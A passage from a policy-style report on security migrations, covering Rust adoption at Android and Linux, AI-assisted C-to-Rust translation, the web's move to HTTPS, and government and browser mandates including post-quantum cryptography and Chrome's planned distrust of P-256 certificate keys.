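Developers need time to learn Rust. Rust code reviews at Android got much faster between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep guesses that this was because the team had become better at Rust. A company starting now should expect worse early figures than Android's.

New Rust code also has to work with old C++ code, which the Rust compiler can't check. Programmers have to write code to connect the two, often in `unsafe` blocks, and update it as both sides change. Google considers this problem important enough that it gave the Rust Foundation $1 million to help the two languages work together. A new program with few links to old code avoids most of this work.

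Makers of cars and aircraft also have to show regulators or customers that their programming tools meet safety standards. By early 2026 several vendors sold versions of Rust qualified for cars, according to Wallach, but vendors were still planning qualification for aviation, rail and space.

The most expensive code to replace is often code that developers are afraid to change. The people who wrote it may have left, and it may have few tests, so the only full description of what it should do is its current behavior, including any bugs that other programs rely on. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines, or $1,000 a line.

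Even a careful rewrite brings new mistakes. Ubuntu, a version of Linux, replaced its basic file commands with Rust versions over three releases. According to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026), auditors found 113 problems in the new code, and Canonical, Ubuntu's developer, published 44 of them as security flaws. One let the delete command bypass the guard against erasing the whole system. None of the 113 was a memory error, the kind of mistake Rust is meant to prevent, but some users got new flaws in commands that had worked for decades.

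### Linux: the pace of people

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, accepted its first Rust code in version 6.1, in December 2022. Nearly four years later, version 7.3 had 120,019 lines of Rust out of 31 million, or 0.39%. More than half of the Rust lines were copies of outside libraries, and only about 56,000 were written for the kernel itself. Android, which started only slightly earlier, has about 5 million lines of Rust.

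Some of the delay came from the tools, since Rust didn't support every type of processor that Linux runs on. The organisations also differ. Google employs most of Android's developers and can decide what language they use. Linux's contributors work for many companies, and each part of the kernel has maintainers, many of whom have written C for decades, who decide what goes into it. When they change a C function that Rust code uses, somebody has to fix the Rust as well, and that work may fall to maintainers who didn't choose to use Rust.

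This led to open conflict. Wedson Almeida Filho, a leader of the project to bring Rust to Linux, stepped down in 2024 and blamed non-technical arguments. In early 2025 Christoph Hellwig, who maintained code that drivers use to share memory with devices, rejected a proposal to let Rust drivers use it, because he thought a kernel in two languages would be too hard to maintain. Better tools could not have settled who would do the extra work. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say, settled it by telling Hellwig that maintainers could ignore Rust but couldn't stop other people's Rust code from using theirs.

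Since then Linux 7.0 has dropped Rust's "experimental" label, and some parts of the kernel accept new drivers only in Rust. Linux's leaders still disagree about how much Rust will help. Torvalds has said that it fixes "a few easy bugs" but not errors of logic. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases, thinks it would have caught about 80% of the kernel's past vulnerabilities. He used to be sceptical, according to the French article *Rust contribuera au succès de Linux et rendra la programmation plus ludique*. Both may be right, because small memory mistakes can account for most recorded vulnerabilities while logic errors cause the most famous attacks.

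### The case for hardening C++ instead

Herb Sutter argues in *Software taketh away faster than hardware giveth* that if most code will stay in C and C++ for years, making those languages safer could protect more people sooner. Sutter led the C++ standards committee for many years, so he has both unusual knowledge of the subject and a stake in the argument.

Sutter argues that critics exaggerate the problem. Only three of the top ten entries in a 2025 list of dangerous software weaknesses concerned language safety, and most of the break-ins that one security company detected in 2024 involved no malicious software. He also objects to statistics that lump C and C++ together, because he thinks C causes most of the trouble. He bases this on a single 2019 comparison, the only reputable public one he knows of.

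His more practical point is that the standard library in C++26, the newest version of the language, has a hardened mode that checks positions in lists and similar structures. An out-of-range `packet[3]` would then stop the program instead of reading whatever came next in memory. Developers can turn this mode on by recompiling, with little or no rewriting. Apple and Google already use such checks across hundreds of millions of lines of code, and lose only a fraction of one percent in speed and memory. Engineers expect the checks to prevent 1,000 to 2,000 new bugs a year at Google alone. Adoption should be quick by this report's earlier reasoning about incentives, since each adopter gives up almost nothing and doesn't have to wait for anyone else.

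The main reply is that these checks cover only part of the problem. They work when a programmer uses the library's own lists, but much old code handles memory addresses directly. They also don't stop a program from using memory it has already released. Google's *Secure by Design* (2024) argues that memory errors have persisted for half a century despite heavy investment in making unsafe languages safer. It also argues that each new protection adds runtime overhead and that attackers eventually find ways around it.

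Hardware can cover some of what the library misses. Recent Apple devices use memory tagging, in which the processor gives each block of memory a four-bit tag and gives the same tag to any address that should reach it. If the tags don't match, the program stops. This works for old C as well as C++, and it can catch the use of released memory. But there are only 16 possible tags, so a random wrong tag would match about once in 16 tries. Tagging also does nothing for computers people already own, which is Wallach's objection.

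Sutter's argument makes the choice between hardening and safe languages look starker than it is in practice. Google does both, and the one memory flaw in Android's Rust code couldn't have been exploited because Android's hardened memory allocator, which hands out memory to programs, had left protected gaps around the affected block. Hardening looks like the better first step for old C++, and a safe language the better choice for new code. Sutter's argument is weakest for new programs, which have nothing to rewrite and much less code to join together.

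### Translating old code with AI

Automatic translation would change these calculations by reducing the work needed to replace old code. An older tool, c2rust, already converts C to Rust mechanically, but its output is nearly all `unsafe` and hard to read. In Wallach's example, it turns a three-line greeting program into more than 30 lines and keeps the original bug.

Wallach runs TRACTOR, a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA that aims to translate C into the kind of Rust a skilled developer would write. Six teams started in June 2025, some relying mostly on AI and others on formal analysis of the code. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes a simple way to combine the two approaches. The system adds a line forbidding `unsafe` code to each translated file, and if the compiler rejects the result, the AI model tries again. By early 2026 DARPA had tested the teams only on small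 programs written for the tests, and Wallach thought it too soon to name a leader.

Test results for translating C to Rust have improved quickly. In 2025, the best model solved 15% of the tasks in CRUST-Bench, a set of 100 C projects, and 37% when it could repair its mistakes (Larson, *Translating C to Rust*, 2025). *SACTOR* (2026) reports 85% success on a sample of 50 of those tasks for Rust that works but still resembles C, and 52% for Rust written in a natural style. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, and the newest models are stronger than any tested.

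Work on real software is more informative. Google used its Gemini model to translate giflib, a library of about 3,000 lines that reads GIF images, from C to Rust. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) describes in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* how engineers corrected the model's handling of memory ownership and of the links to C, then checked that both versions gave identical results on more than 30 million real images. Six days of automated testing also found a memory flaw in the original. By the time outside researchers reported that flaw publicly, Google was already running the Rust version, which didn't have it. The Rust version was about as fast, and Google could remove the isolation around the old one, which cut some delays.

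The largest example is Bun, a tool for running JavaScript that was written in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer much as C does. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Anthropic's Claude moved its 535,496 lines to Rust in 11 days, which Sumner thought would have taken a small team a year. Two further copies reviewed each piece of code, and Bun's own tests, with about a million checks, showed whether the new version behaved like the old one. Willison (2026) put the cost at around $165,000 at public prices, or about 31 cents a line, compared with the $1,000 in Wallach's estimate. The $165,000 leaves out the engineers' time. Anthropic owns Bun and sells Claude, so it had a strong incentive to make the project succeed, but Willison later found the Rust version running inside Anthropic's coding tool, which people use on millions of devices.

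Bun's port also kept the old code's structure and left `unsafe` parts for the team to clean up later. The reviewing copies caught one mistake that would have freed the same memory twice, in code the Rust compiler had accepted. A quick translation like this is a first step toward memory safety, but the full guarantee comes only as the team removes the `unsafe` code.

Few old C programs have a million checks. Without good tests, a team can get a translation in days and then spend months working out whether to trust it. Wallach expects it to be harder to produce evidence that the two versions match than to produce the translation, and IFP, an American policy institute, argues that human review is now the bottleneck. Canonical evidently doesn't consider the problem solved either. *Canonical is Funding a PhD to Automate C to Rust Translation* (Rudra, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company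 was paying for a three-year project to translate hundreds of thousands of lines.

In June 2025 MIT reported that security experts expected full adoption of memory safety to take "likely decades", though the most important parts of a system such as a fighter jet could be done in perhaps five years. Nobody appears to have published a revised estimate since. For a well-tested library whose owner wants to move, decades now looks far too long, and a few months seems realistic. The estimate holds up better for certified systems, programs without tests, and devices that rarely get updates, where writing the new code was never the only obstacle. US agencies have asked software makers for plans to deal with such code, but those plans don't provide money for the testing.

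## Moving many independent parties at once: HTTP to HTTPS

Google could choose the language for new Android code because it employed most of the developers, but nobody has that authority over the web's millions of separately owned sites. In 2015, 21 years after Netscape introduced HTTPS, browsers still loaded most pages without it. Within about five years they loaded nearly all pages with it, after browser makers, hosting companies and a small non-profit had made switching easier for site owners and staying on HTTP less attractive.

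### How HTTPS works

Besides encrypting traffic, HTTPS detects tampering and uses a certificate to confirm which site the browser has reached. A certificate is a small file that links a site's name, such as example.com, to a public key. The site's owner keeps a matching private key secret. An organisation known as a *certificate authority* signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the name, and each browser comes with a list of authorities it accepts. When someone opens a page:

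1. The server sends its certificate.
2. The browser checks that an authority on its list signed the certificate, that the name matches the address bar, and that the certificate hasn't expired.
3. The server proves that it holds the private key. An impostor can copy the certificate, which is public, but can't do this.
4. The browser and the server agree on a temporary key and use it to encrypt everything else they send.

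Even with HTTPS, someone watching the network can often tell which site a person is visiting, though not what they read there. A certificate also doesn't show that a site is honest. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) notes that by some measures more than half of phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, use HTTPS.

### What held sites back before 2015

Certificates were expensive. In 2015 the five largest commercial authorities charged an average of $178 for a one-year certificate covering a single name, according to Aas and colleagues, with prices from $69 to $399. Another authority gave non-commercial sites free certificates but charged for cancelling them, which caused trouble when the Heartbleed flaw forced many sites to replace theirs.

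Getting a certificate was also tedious. The owner had to create the keys, prove control of the name by hand, pay, sometimes wait for days, and then configure the server, often by copying commands from a tutorial. Installation alone often took an administrator more than an hour, and the whole process had to be repeated every year or so. Owners let about 20% of certificates lapse, and browsers show an alarming error to anyone who visits a site with a lapsed certificate. Careless owners could therefore lose visitors by adopting HTTPS, a risk they avoided by staying with HTTP.

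For a small-site owner who paid the average price and spent two hours on the work at $60 an hour, HTTPS would have cost about $300 a year. Most of the benefit went to visitors, who were the ones using café and hotel networks. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses* (Aertsen, 2016) similarly attributes the delay to technical complexity and poor economic incentives.

Larger sites had a different problem, because their pages contained adverts, tracking code and other material from many companies. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, by Felt, Barnes and colleagues, counted 262 requests to 41 sources for the Washington Post's homepage. Once a page uses HTTPS, browsers refuse to run scripts loaded without it, so parts of the page can stop working. If each of the 41 sources independently had a 95% chance of supporting HTTPS, the chance that all of them did would be 0.95⁴¹, or about 12%. The site would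 have to persuade or replace any that didn't support it, and an advertising company had little reason to add HTTPS while few of its customers used it. This part of the migration had a tipping point, much like the earlier file-signing example.

Some owners also worried that encryption would slow their pages. By the time most sites switched, encryption added almost no delay in typical use, and the Chromium Blog (2016) pointed out that the web's fastest performance was available only over HTTPS.

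### Five measures that changed the costs

**A small reward in search results.** In August 2014 Google began ranking HTTPS sites slightly higher. According to Google's *HTTPS as a ranking signal* (2014), the change affected fewer than 1% of searches and carried less weight than content quality, though Google said it might strengthen the signal later. The change gave site owners a private benefit from switching but did not make switching cheaper.

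Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015, made certificates free and automated most of the work of getting them. A program on the owner's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt sends back a random value. The program usually puts this value in a file at an agreed address on the site. Let's Encrypt then fetches the file and issues the certificate if the value is correct, since only someone who controls the site should be able to put the file there. The program installs the certificate and repeats the process before the certificate expires. Let's Encrypt made its certificates last only 90 days, partly to encourage owners to automate renewals.

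Sponsors pay for the service, and automation keeps it affordable for them. In May 2019, the non-profit behind it had 13 full-time staff and had issued more than half a billion certificates.

Let's Encrypt also avoided the bootstrapping problem because an established authority had vouched for it. Nearly every browser accepted its certificates from the start, so the first site to use one got the full benefit. Aas and colleagues contrast this with DANE, which came out in 2012 and also let sites prove their identity without paying an authority. Browser makers had no reason to support DANE until sites used it, and sites had no reason to use it until browsers supported it, so hardly anyone adopted it.

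**Switching customers in bulk.** Many owners of small sites have a hosting company run the server for them. By 2019 about 200 hosting companies, including WordPress and Squarespace, had built Let's Encrypt into their systems. Some gave every customer HTTPS automatically. One company, Unified Layer, hosted nearly 34 million of the domain names with Let's Encrypt certificates, or 27% of those in public use. Like the model hub in the earlier example, a host could do the work once for all its customers. Having to buy each certificate would have made this much harder.

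Browser makers required HTTPS for new features such as notifications and pages that work offline. They also removed some existing features from HTTP sites. In April 2016, Chrome stopped letting HTTP sites ask for a visitor's location, which broke any that relied on it.

**Warning labels.** In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox began warning people who were about to enter a password or card number on an HTTP page. Chrome extended its "Not secure" label to all HTTP pages in 2018. The label imposed no direct penalty on site owners, but it showed visitors a risk they couldn't see before, so an owner who did nothing might look careless. This addressed the same problem as in the used-car comparison, where buyers can't reward quality because they can't see it.

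Governments played a part as well, and the United States ordered its federal agencies to use HTTPS on their sites.

### How quickly sites moved

*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports, from Google's own figures, that HTTPS rose from about 30% to 45% of page loads in Chrome in 2015 to about 95% to 99% by around 2020, then levelled off. Firefox users saw a similar rise from a similar start. According to ISRG (2019), the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt, the encrypted share of page loads rose from 39% to over 80% in the four years after it issued its first certificates.

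These figures count page loads, and most page loads go to a small number of popular sites. Felt and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, also scanned the sites themselves. They called HTTPS a site's default if the site redirected HTTP visitors to the encrypted version.

| | Early 2016 | February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 popular sites not owned by Google: HTTPS available | 39% | 54% |
| 100 popular sites not owned by Google: HTTPS the default | 24% | 44% |
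| About a million sites: HTTPS available | 30% | 40% |
| About a million sites: HTTPS the default | 5% | 10% |

(The paper's text gives the last figure as 17%, but its results table gives 10%.) Either way, the great majority of sites still didn't use HTTPS by default in early 2017, when Chrome users on Windows in the United States were spending 76% of their browsing time on HTTPS pages. The equivalent figure was 52% in Japan and 44% in South Korea, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

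Even the share of page loads that use HTTPS depends partly on how people browse. Suppose two people search on Google, which uses HTTPS, and each visits the same nine HTTP pages from the results. If the first person opens every page in a new tab, Felt and colleagues would count one encrypted load out of ten, or 10%. If the second goes back to the results between pages, they would count nine out of 18, or 50%, although both people read the same pages. The researchers therefore also measured time spent on pages, and they recommended choosing a measure to fit the decision being made.

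They predicted that popular sites would be almost entirely on HTTPS within 18 months and desktop browsing largely on HTTPS within two years. They expected less popular sites to take another five years unless a new tool or hosting service sped things up.

### Which measures made the difference

Felt and colleagues credited public demand and the HTTPS-only features for progress among popular sites, and Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms for progress among smaller ones. They relied on informed judgement and did not test these explanations. In 2025, *The State of https Adoption on the Web*, by Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, listed much the same influences without estimating how much each had contributed.

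Let's Encrypt's contribution is the easiest to isolate, because each certificate shows which authority issued it. Aas and colleagues, many of whom founded the service, found that most sites using it were new to HTTPS. But popular sites relied on it much less. In January 2019 it supplied certificates to 35% of the HTTPS sites among the top million but only 5% of those among the top thousand. Of the long-lived popular sites that used it, 75% had already had HTTPS through another authority.

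Let's Encrypt certificates protected less than 4% of the secure connections made by users of Firefox's test version, so Let's Encrypt can't have directly caused much of the rise in HTTPS page loads, although it brought HTTPS to a vast number of small sites. It might have helped indirectly by forcing commercial authorities to cut their prices, but their list prices had stayed the same or risen by 2019.

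Aas and colleagues also followed about 141,000 sites that stayed among the top million from 2015 to 2019. The last column below shows the net share of the remaining HTTP sites that switched to HTTPS, as a yearly rate calculated from their counts.

| Period | Sites without HTTPS at the start | At the end | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 to February 2017 | 62,142 | 48,511 | 16% |
| February 2017 to January 2018 | 48,511 | 30,115 | 41% |
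| January 2018 to January 2019 | 30,115 | 20,362 | 32% |

The rate more than doubled in 2017, the year browsers began warning about HTTP pages that asked for passwords or card numbers. Let's Encrypt had already been open for over a year. The timing fits the prediction that adoption bunches around the date a consequence takes effect, but it is weak evidence that the warnings caused the jump. More hosting companies and advertisers were adding HTTPS at the same time, which made switching easier for everyone else. The rate didn't rise again when browsers extended the warning to all HTTP pages in 2018, but browser makers had announced further steps in advance, so some site owners may have switched early to avoid them.

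Researchers can probably no longer separate the effects of the search ranking, the restricted features and the labels, because each applied to nearly every site at once and left no comparison group. If browser makers had first introduced the labels in a few randomly chosen countries, researchers could have compared local sites in those countries with sites elsewhere.

### Why the last few percent stalled

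Most of the remaining HTTP traffic goes to private networks. A home router's settings page, for example, often has the address 192.168.0.1. Millions of routers share that address, so nobody owns it, and no authority can issue a certificate for it. In early 2025, 5.5% of Firefox page loads used HTTP to reach local addresses, and 2.4% used it to reach public sites. Leaving out private sites raises the HTTPS share in Chrome from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux, which many software developers use, and from 95% to 98% on Windows.

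A browser rule meant to encourage HTTPS also kept some public sites on HTTP, because it blocked HTTPS pages from sending unencrypted commands. For example, a router maker might run a setup page on the public web that sends such commands to the router in a customer's home. The maker had to leave that page on HTTP for it to work. Chrome now allows an HTTPS page to send these commands if the user agrees.

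Other public sites appeared to have finished moving to HTTPS. Someone who types example.com may first reach an HTTP address that immediately redirects them to an HTTPS page. The visitor normally sees only the secure page, but an attacker on the network can hijack the first request and send them somewhere else. Thompson and colleagues found that many of the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic could have fixed this fairly easily but hadn't paid attention to it.

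Some places are much further behind. Kerschbaumer and colleagues found that Firefox users loaded 98% of pages over HTTPS in Denmark but 51% in Sudan and 55% in Myanmar. Google's *HTTPS encryption on the web* reports that some countries and organisations block or degrade HTTPS traffic, and that some old devices can't support modern encryption and may never get an update that adds it.

There are also old sites that nobody maintains. Kerschbaumer and colleagues at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, don't want browsers to block these sites, because people would lose access to their content. They suggest blocking HTTP only for sites created after a certain date. That would resemble Android's approach of making new code safe and leaving most old code alone, but browsers have no reliable way to tell how old a site is.

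### Chrome's final step

With 98% of page loads encrypted, someone who opens 100 pages a day still makes about two unprotected requests, and an attacker needs only one. According to DeBlasio and colleagues, the "Not secure" label couldn't deal with this because people often don't notice it, it never appears during a quick redirect, and it appears only after the browser has sent and received data over the insecure connection.

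Chrome tries HTTPS first and, if that fails, asks the user before connecting over HTTP. Google introduced this prompt in stages.

| Date | Who gets the prompt |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Users who turn it on |
| 2025 | A small percentage of users, as a trial |
| April 2026 | More than a billion users who had chosen enhanced protection |
| October 2026 | Everyone, unless they turn it off |

9to5Google (2023) reported in August that Google was also experimenting with protection for sites that a user normally reached over HTTPS, and considering it for people who rarely used HTTP. Both approaches would have started with the cases where a warning was least likely to disrupt users.

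Leaving the prompt as an option would have protected few people. Firefox has a similar setting, and only about two million people have ever turned it on, in a browser with well over 140 million users. About a third of them turned it off again.

The main risk of showing everyone the warning was that people would see it so often that they stopped reading it, so Google's developers limited its use in two ways. Chrome doesn't show it for private addresses, where HTTPS is hard to get and an attacker would have to be on the same local network. Chrome also keeps each approval for 15 days and renews it whenever the user returns, according to Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome's "Ask-before-HTTP" warning*. A person who visits an HTTP site every week may see the warning only once.

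In the 2025 trial, the typical user saw less than one warning a week. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that when the prompt reached everyone, nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warnings in a given week and fewer than 1% saw three or more. Phone users saw warnings even less often. Safari, Firefox and Edge also try HTTPS first, but they warn before falling back to HTTP only if the user has turned that warning on.

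### Why the strongest measure came last

In 2015, a prompt like this would have appeared too often for people to tolerate. Suppose someone visits 20 unfamiliar public sites a week. If 60% of them lacked HTTPS, they would see 12 prompts a week and would soon click through them without thinking, or change browser. If 2% lacked it, they would see one about every two and a half weeks. Felt and colleagues warned in 2017 that people might stop noticing a frightening warning if they saw it constantly, and advised browser makers to check the effect in each country first.

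The order of the measures mattered because each one made the next less disruptive. Let's Encrypt and the hosting companies made switching cheap before browser labels embarrassed sites that hadn't switched, and Chrome began interrupting people with a prompt only when it would disrupt few sites. If browser makers had started with the prompt, they would have punished site owners who faced a $178 bill and depended on advertisers that didn't support HTTPS.

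Waiting also left people exposed between 2020 and 2026, when the HTTPS share hardly moved, on sites whose owners could have switched for free. Google might have been able to act sooner. It didn't add the version of the setting that ignores private addresses until 2024, so part of the delay came from working out how to limit the number of warnings rather than from waiting for more sites to switch.

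PyTorch's developers gave most users six months of warnings before a change that still affected about 15% of popular pickle-only repositories. Google, by contrast, announced the date of Chrome's change a year ahead, ran a trial, and contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic so they could fix their sites first. Opting out also does less damage in Chrome. Someone who approves one HTTP site is still protected on all the others, whereas flair's opt-out removes the protection from every model loaded through the library.

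## Setting mandates and deadlines

Google gave site owners a year's notice of Chrome's prompt for unencrypted sites. On 3 December 2026, it announced a harsher measure with only 102 days' notice. From 15 March 2027, Google intends Chrome to stop trusting some encrypted sites because of the type of key behind their certificates. Few owners would replace a working certificate that quickly unless they had to.

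Browser makers are gatekeepers because they can stop accepting an old technology. Governments can also issue mandates by ordering their own agencies to change or by passing laws that bind everyone who sells a product.

### Why a mandate needs a consequence

In the earlier estimate of whether adopters will switch, a mandate adds to *P*, the outside pressure. Its size is roughly

*P* = *q* × *F*

where *q* is the chance that someone notices a refusal and acts on it, and *F* is what the adopter then loses. The small research team in that example gained $400 from switching and spent $1,200, so it needed another $800 of pressure. If an inspector caught one offender in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $8,000. If detection were certain, anything over $800 would do. A browser checks a site's certificate whenever it makes a new secure connection, so its maker can enforce a rule without inspectors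 or courts.

The same example illustrates the general case for mandates. Switching was worth a combined $3,400 to the team and the people who downloaded its models, so forcing the team to switch would leave it $800 worse off but the whole group $2,200 better off.

### Orders to government agencies

In June 2015 the White House Office of Management and Budget ordered federal agencies to serve all their public websites only over HTTPS. New sites had to comply from launch and existing ones by 31 December 2016. The order didn't require HTTPS on internal networks. A public dashboard showed each agency's progress, but there was no fine for missing the deadline.

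Agencies evidently hadn't finished by then. In October 2017 the Department of Homeland Security, which can issue binding security directives to civilian agencies, gave them 120 days to do what the 2015 order had required.

An older order, to adopt DNSSEC, had a weaker result. DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the system that turns website names into network addresses, so that computers can detect forged answers. OMB told agencies to adopt it by December 2009 and set a separate deadline for submitting their plans. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) notes that agencies already had guidance and a pilot to practise on. Nearly 17 years later, government scans still find federal domains without signatures. The scans can't show whether agencies check signatures inside their own networks, which is also necessary to detect forged answers.

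The US government is now trying again with *post-quantum cryptography*, encryption and signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. President Trump signed an executive order on 22 June 2026. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), sent two days later, gives agencies instructions for carrying it out. The order requires each agency to name someone to lead the work, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026).

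| Who has to act | What they have to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers of new equipment for US national security systems | Require post-quantum algorithms | From 1 January 2027 |
| US agencies, for their most important systems | Change how computers agree encryption keys | 2030 |
| US agencies, for their most important systems | Change digital signatures | 2031 |
| UK organisations, for their highest-priority systems | Finish migrating | End of 2030 |
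| US agencies and UK organisations, for everything else | Finish migrating | 2035 |

Reports conflict on the US deadline for finishing the federal migration to quantum-resistant encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) gives 2035, while *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the order moved the deadline to 2030. The White House's summary gives 2030 and 2031 as deadlines for high-value systems, which fits Matishak and Martin's account better.

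The purchasing rule may be the most effective of these, because a supplier that ignores it loses the sale. Hurst points out that a buyer can ask a supplier to demonstrate how a device would switch algorithms. If switching would require replacing the circuit board, the buyer can still choose another product.

### A law on sellers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. It requires manufacturers to supply products with a "secure by default configuration" and to let users restore that configuration. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a tailor-made product.

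Under the Act as adopted, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026. The rule on defaults applies only from 11 December 2027, so it is too early to measure whether it works. National authorities will be able to order unsafe products off the market and fine manufacturers up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Under the Act, a product already on the market before December 2027 has to meet the new design rules only if its manufacturer substantially modifies it afterwards. Like Android's approach to memory safety, this focuses effort on new products, but an existing connected device with a risky default could stay in use for many years.

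The Act would probably affect a library like PyTorch only indirectly. Developers who publish free software outside a commercial activity are exempt, and foundations that support such software have lighter duties and don't face fines. But a company that builds a free library into a product it sells must check that the library doesn't make the product unsafe. Such a company would have a reason to look for opt-outs like flair's, which currently have almost no consequences for the people who add them.

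### A request without a penalty

In guidance updated in January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI asked software makers to publish memory-safety plans by 1 January 2026 for existing products written in languages such as C and C++. Each plan was to explain how the maker would remove memory flaws, starting with the most exposed code, such as code that handles network traffic or encryption. Products whose support would end before 2030 were exempt. The guidance was voluntary, so *P* was close to zero for any company whose customers didn't ask about it.

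Nobody appears to have counted how many companies published a plan. A researcher could start by listing the companies whose products appear in CISA's public catalogue of flaws that attackers have used, then searching for a plan from each. That count would still overstate the request's effect, because some companies had already chosen a strategy. Google, for example, had described its own in 2024.

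### Chrome's deadline for P-256 keys

P-256 is an *elliptic curve*, a mathematical structure that computers use to make pairs of keys. The owner picks a secret number *k*, which can have nearly 80 digits, and starts from a published point *G* on the curve. Adding *G* to itself *k* times gives the public key:

*Q* = *kG*

A computer can calculate *Q* almost instantly by using shortcuts such as repeatedly doubling the point. Finding *k* from *Q* is far harder. The best publicly known method for ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, more than anyone can carry out. A larger curve, P-384, raises that to about 2¹⁹². A powerful enough quantum computer could break both curves, as well as RSA, an older system that doesn't use curves.

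On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA (2026) said AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some systems in use, but it didn't identify the systems. It also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. In a joint statement with CISA and the White House's cyber office, the agency said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

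A day later, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome will show a full-page warning on any site whose certificate depends on an authority's P-256 key. An authority's main key usually signs a second key, which then signs the site's certificate, so site owners have to check the authority's keys as well as their own. Google also encouraged owners to replace P-256 keys on their own servers, but set no deadline for that.

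An authority's key matters more because anyone who worked out the secret half could forge a certificate for any website. A site owner can't prevent this by moving to a safer authority, since an attacker could still use the old authority's key to forge a certificate and fool anyone whose browser accepts that key. Hurst makes the same point about adding a new trusted key without removing the old one. Even if 99% of sites moved voluntarily, visitors would be safe only once their browsers rejected the old keys.

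For most affected site owners, it should be fairly easy to get a replacement certificate from an authority that doesn't use P-256 for its own keys. Let's Encrypt already uses 384-bit keys for its elliptic-curve chains, according to Cyber Security News Report's *Chrome will distrust P-256 CA keys on March 15, 2027* (2026). Google said it had contacted every authority with affected keys, but it didn't announce how many sites would need new certificates. Compliance can't be measured until March 2027.

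### What the NSA's warning implied

The agencies left people to guess which systems the discoveries affected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit curves, including P-256 and the similar Curve25519, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. The NSA had told operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521 but had not listed RSA as a concern. Valsorda also inferred that the attack would run on ordinary computers, because the agency mentioned no breakthrough in building quantum computers.

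Hurst was less sure. The NSA's new list might have looked the same without any discovery, because the agency's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. He thought the urgency could simply reflect AI's progress in mathematics and the government's experience of how slowly its own systems change.

*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms, said there was no immediate threat and didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, but Whitehouse said its deadlines "aren't optional".

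The security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256 was broken. He stressed that cryptographers call a system broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet attack it in practice (Schneier, 2026, *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed, went further and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

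Chrome's choice of P-256 is some evidence for Valsorda's reading. Hurst's explanation accounts for the NSA's list, but it less easily explains why a browser maker would give certificate authorities just over three months to stop relying on one particular curve. Google may have known more than it published, or it may have been following the NSA's advice. Either way, owners of affected sites had to replace their certificates.

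### How far post-quantum protection had already spread

Post-quantum methods had already spread widely for agreeing the temporary key that encrypts an HTTPS connection, but hardly at all for certificates.

Cloudflare, whose network sits between visitors and many websites, was using post-quantum key exchange for 73% of human connections, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). Whitehouse put the figure for British internet traffic at about 70%. Most of these people had probably never heard of post-quantum cryptography. Chrome and Edge have supported it since version 131 and Firefox since version 132, and Cloudflare turned it on for every domain it serves, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide*. The new default rarely breaks anything because connections can fall back on the old method if either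 end doesn't support the new one.

The 73% covers only the connection between the visitor and Cloudflare. Cloudflare often has to fetch the page from the customer's own server over a second connection. Cloudflare's *Automatic Key Exchange* (September 2026) describes a system that tests which methods each customer's server supports and chooses a post-quantum one where possible. A customer with an old server still gets the weaker protection on the second connection.

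Certificates are harder, because authorities, servers and browsers all have to support a new kind before sites can rely on it. Google expects authorities to offer post-quantum certificates early in 2027, and most other major browser makers plan to support them. Until then, P-384 and RSA are stopgaps.

### The case against mandates

People can comply with a mandate on paper without getting any safer. The DNSSEC order set deadlines for both plans and the work itself, while the memory-safety request covered only plans. An agency that signs its domains but never checks anyone else's signatures can pass a public scan while its staff remain exposed. Chrome's rule is harder to satisfy this way because the browser tests the certificate itself, but a site could still replace its certificate and ignore Google's advice about the site's keys.

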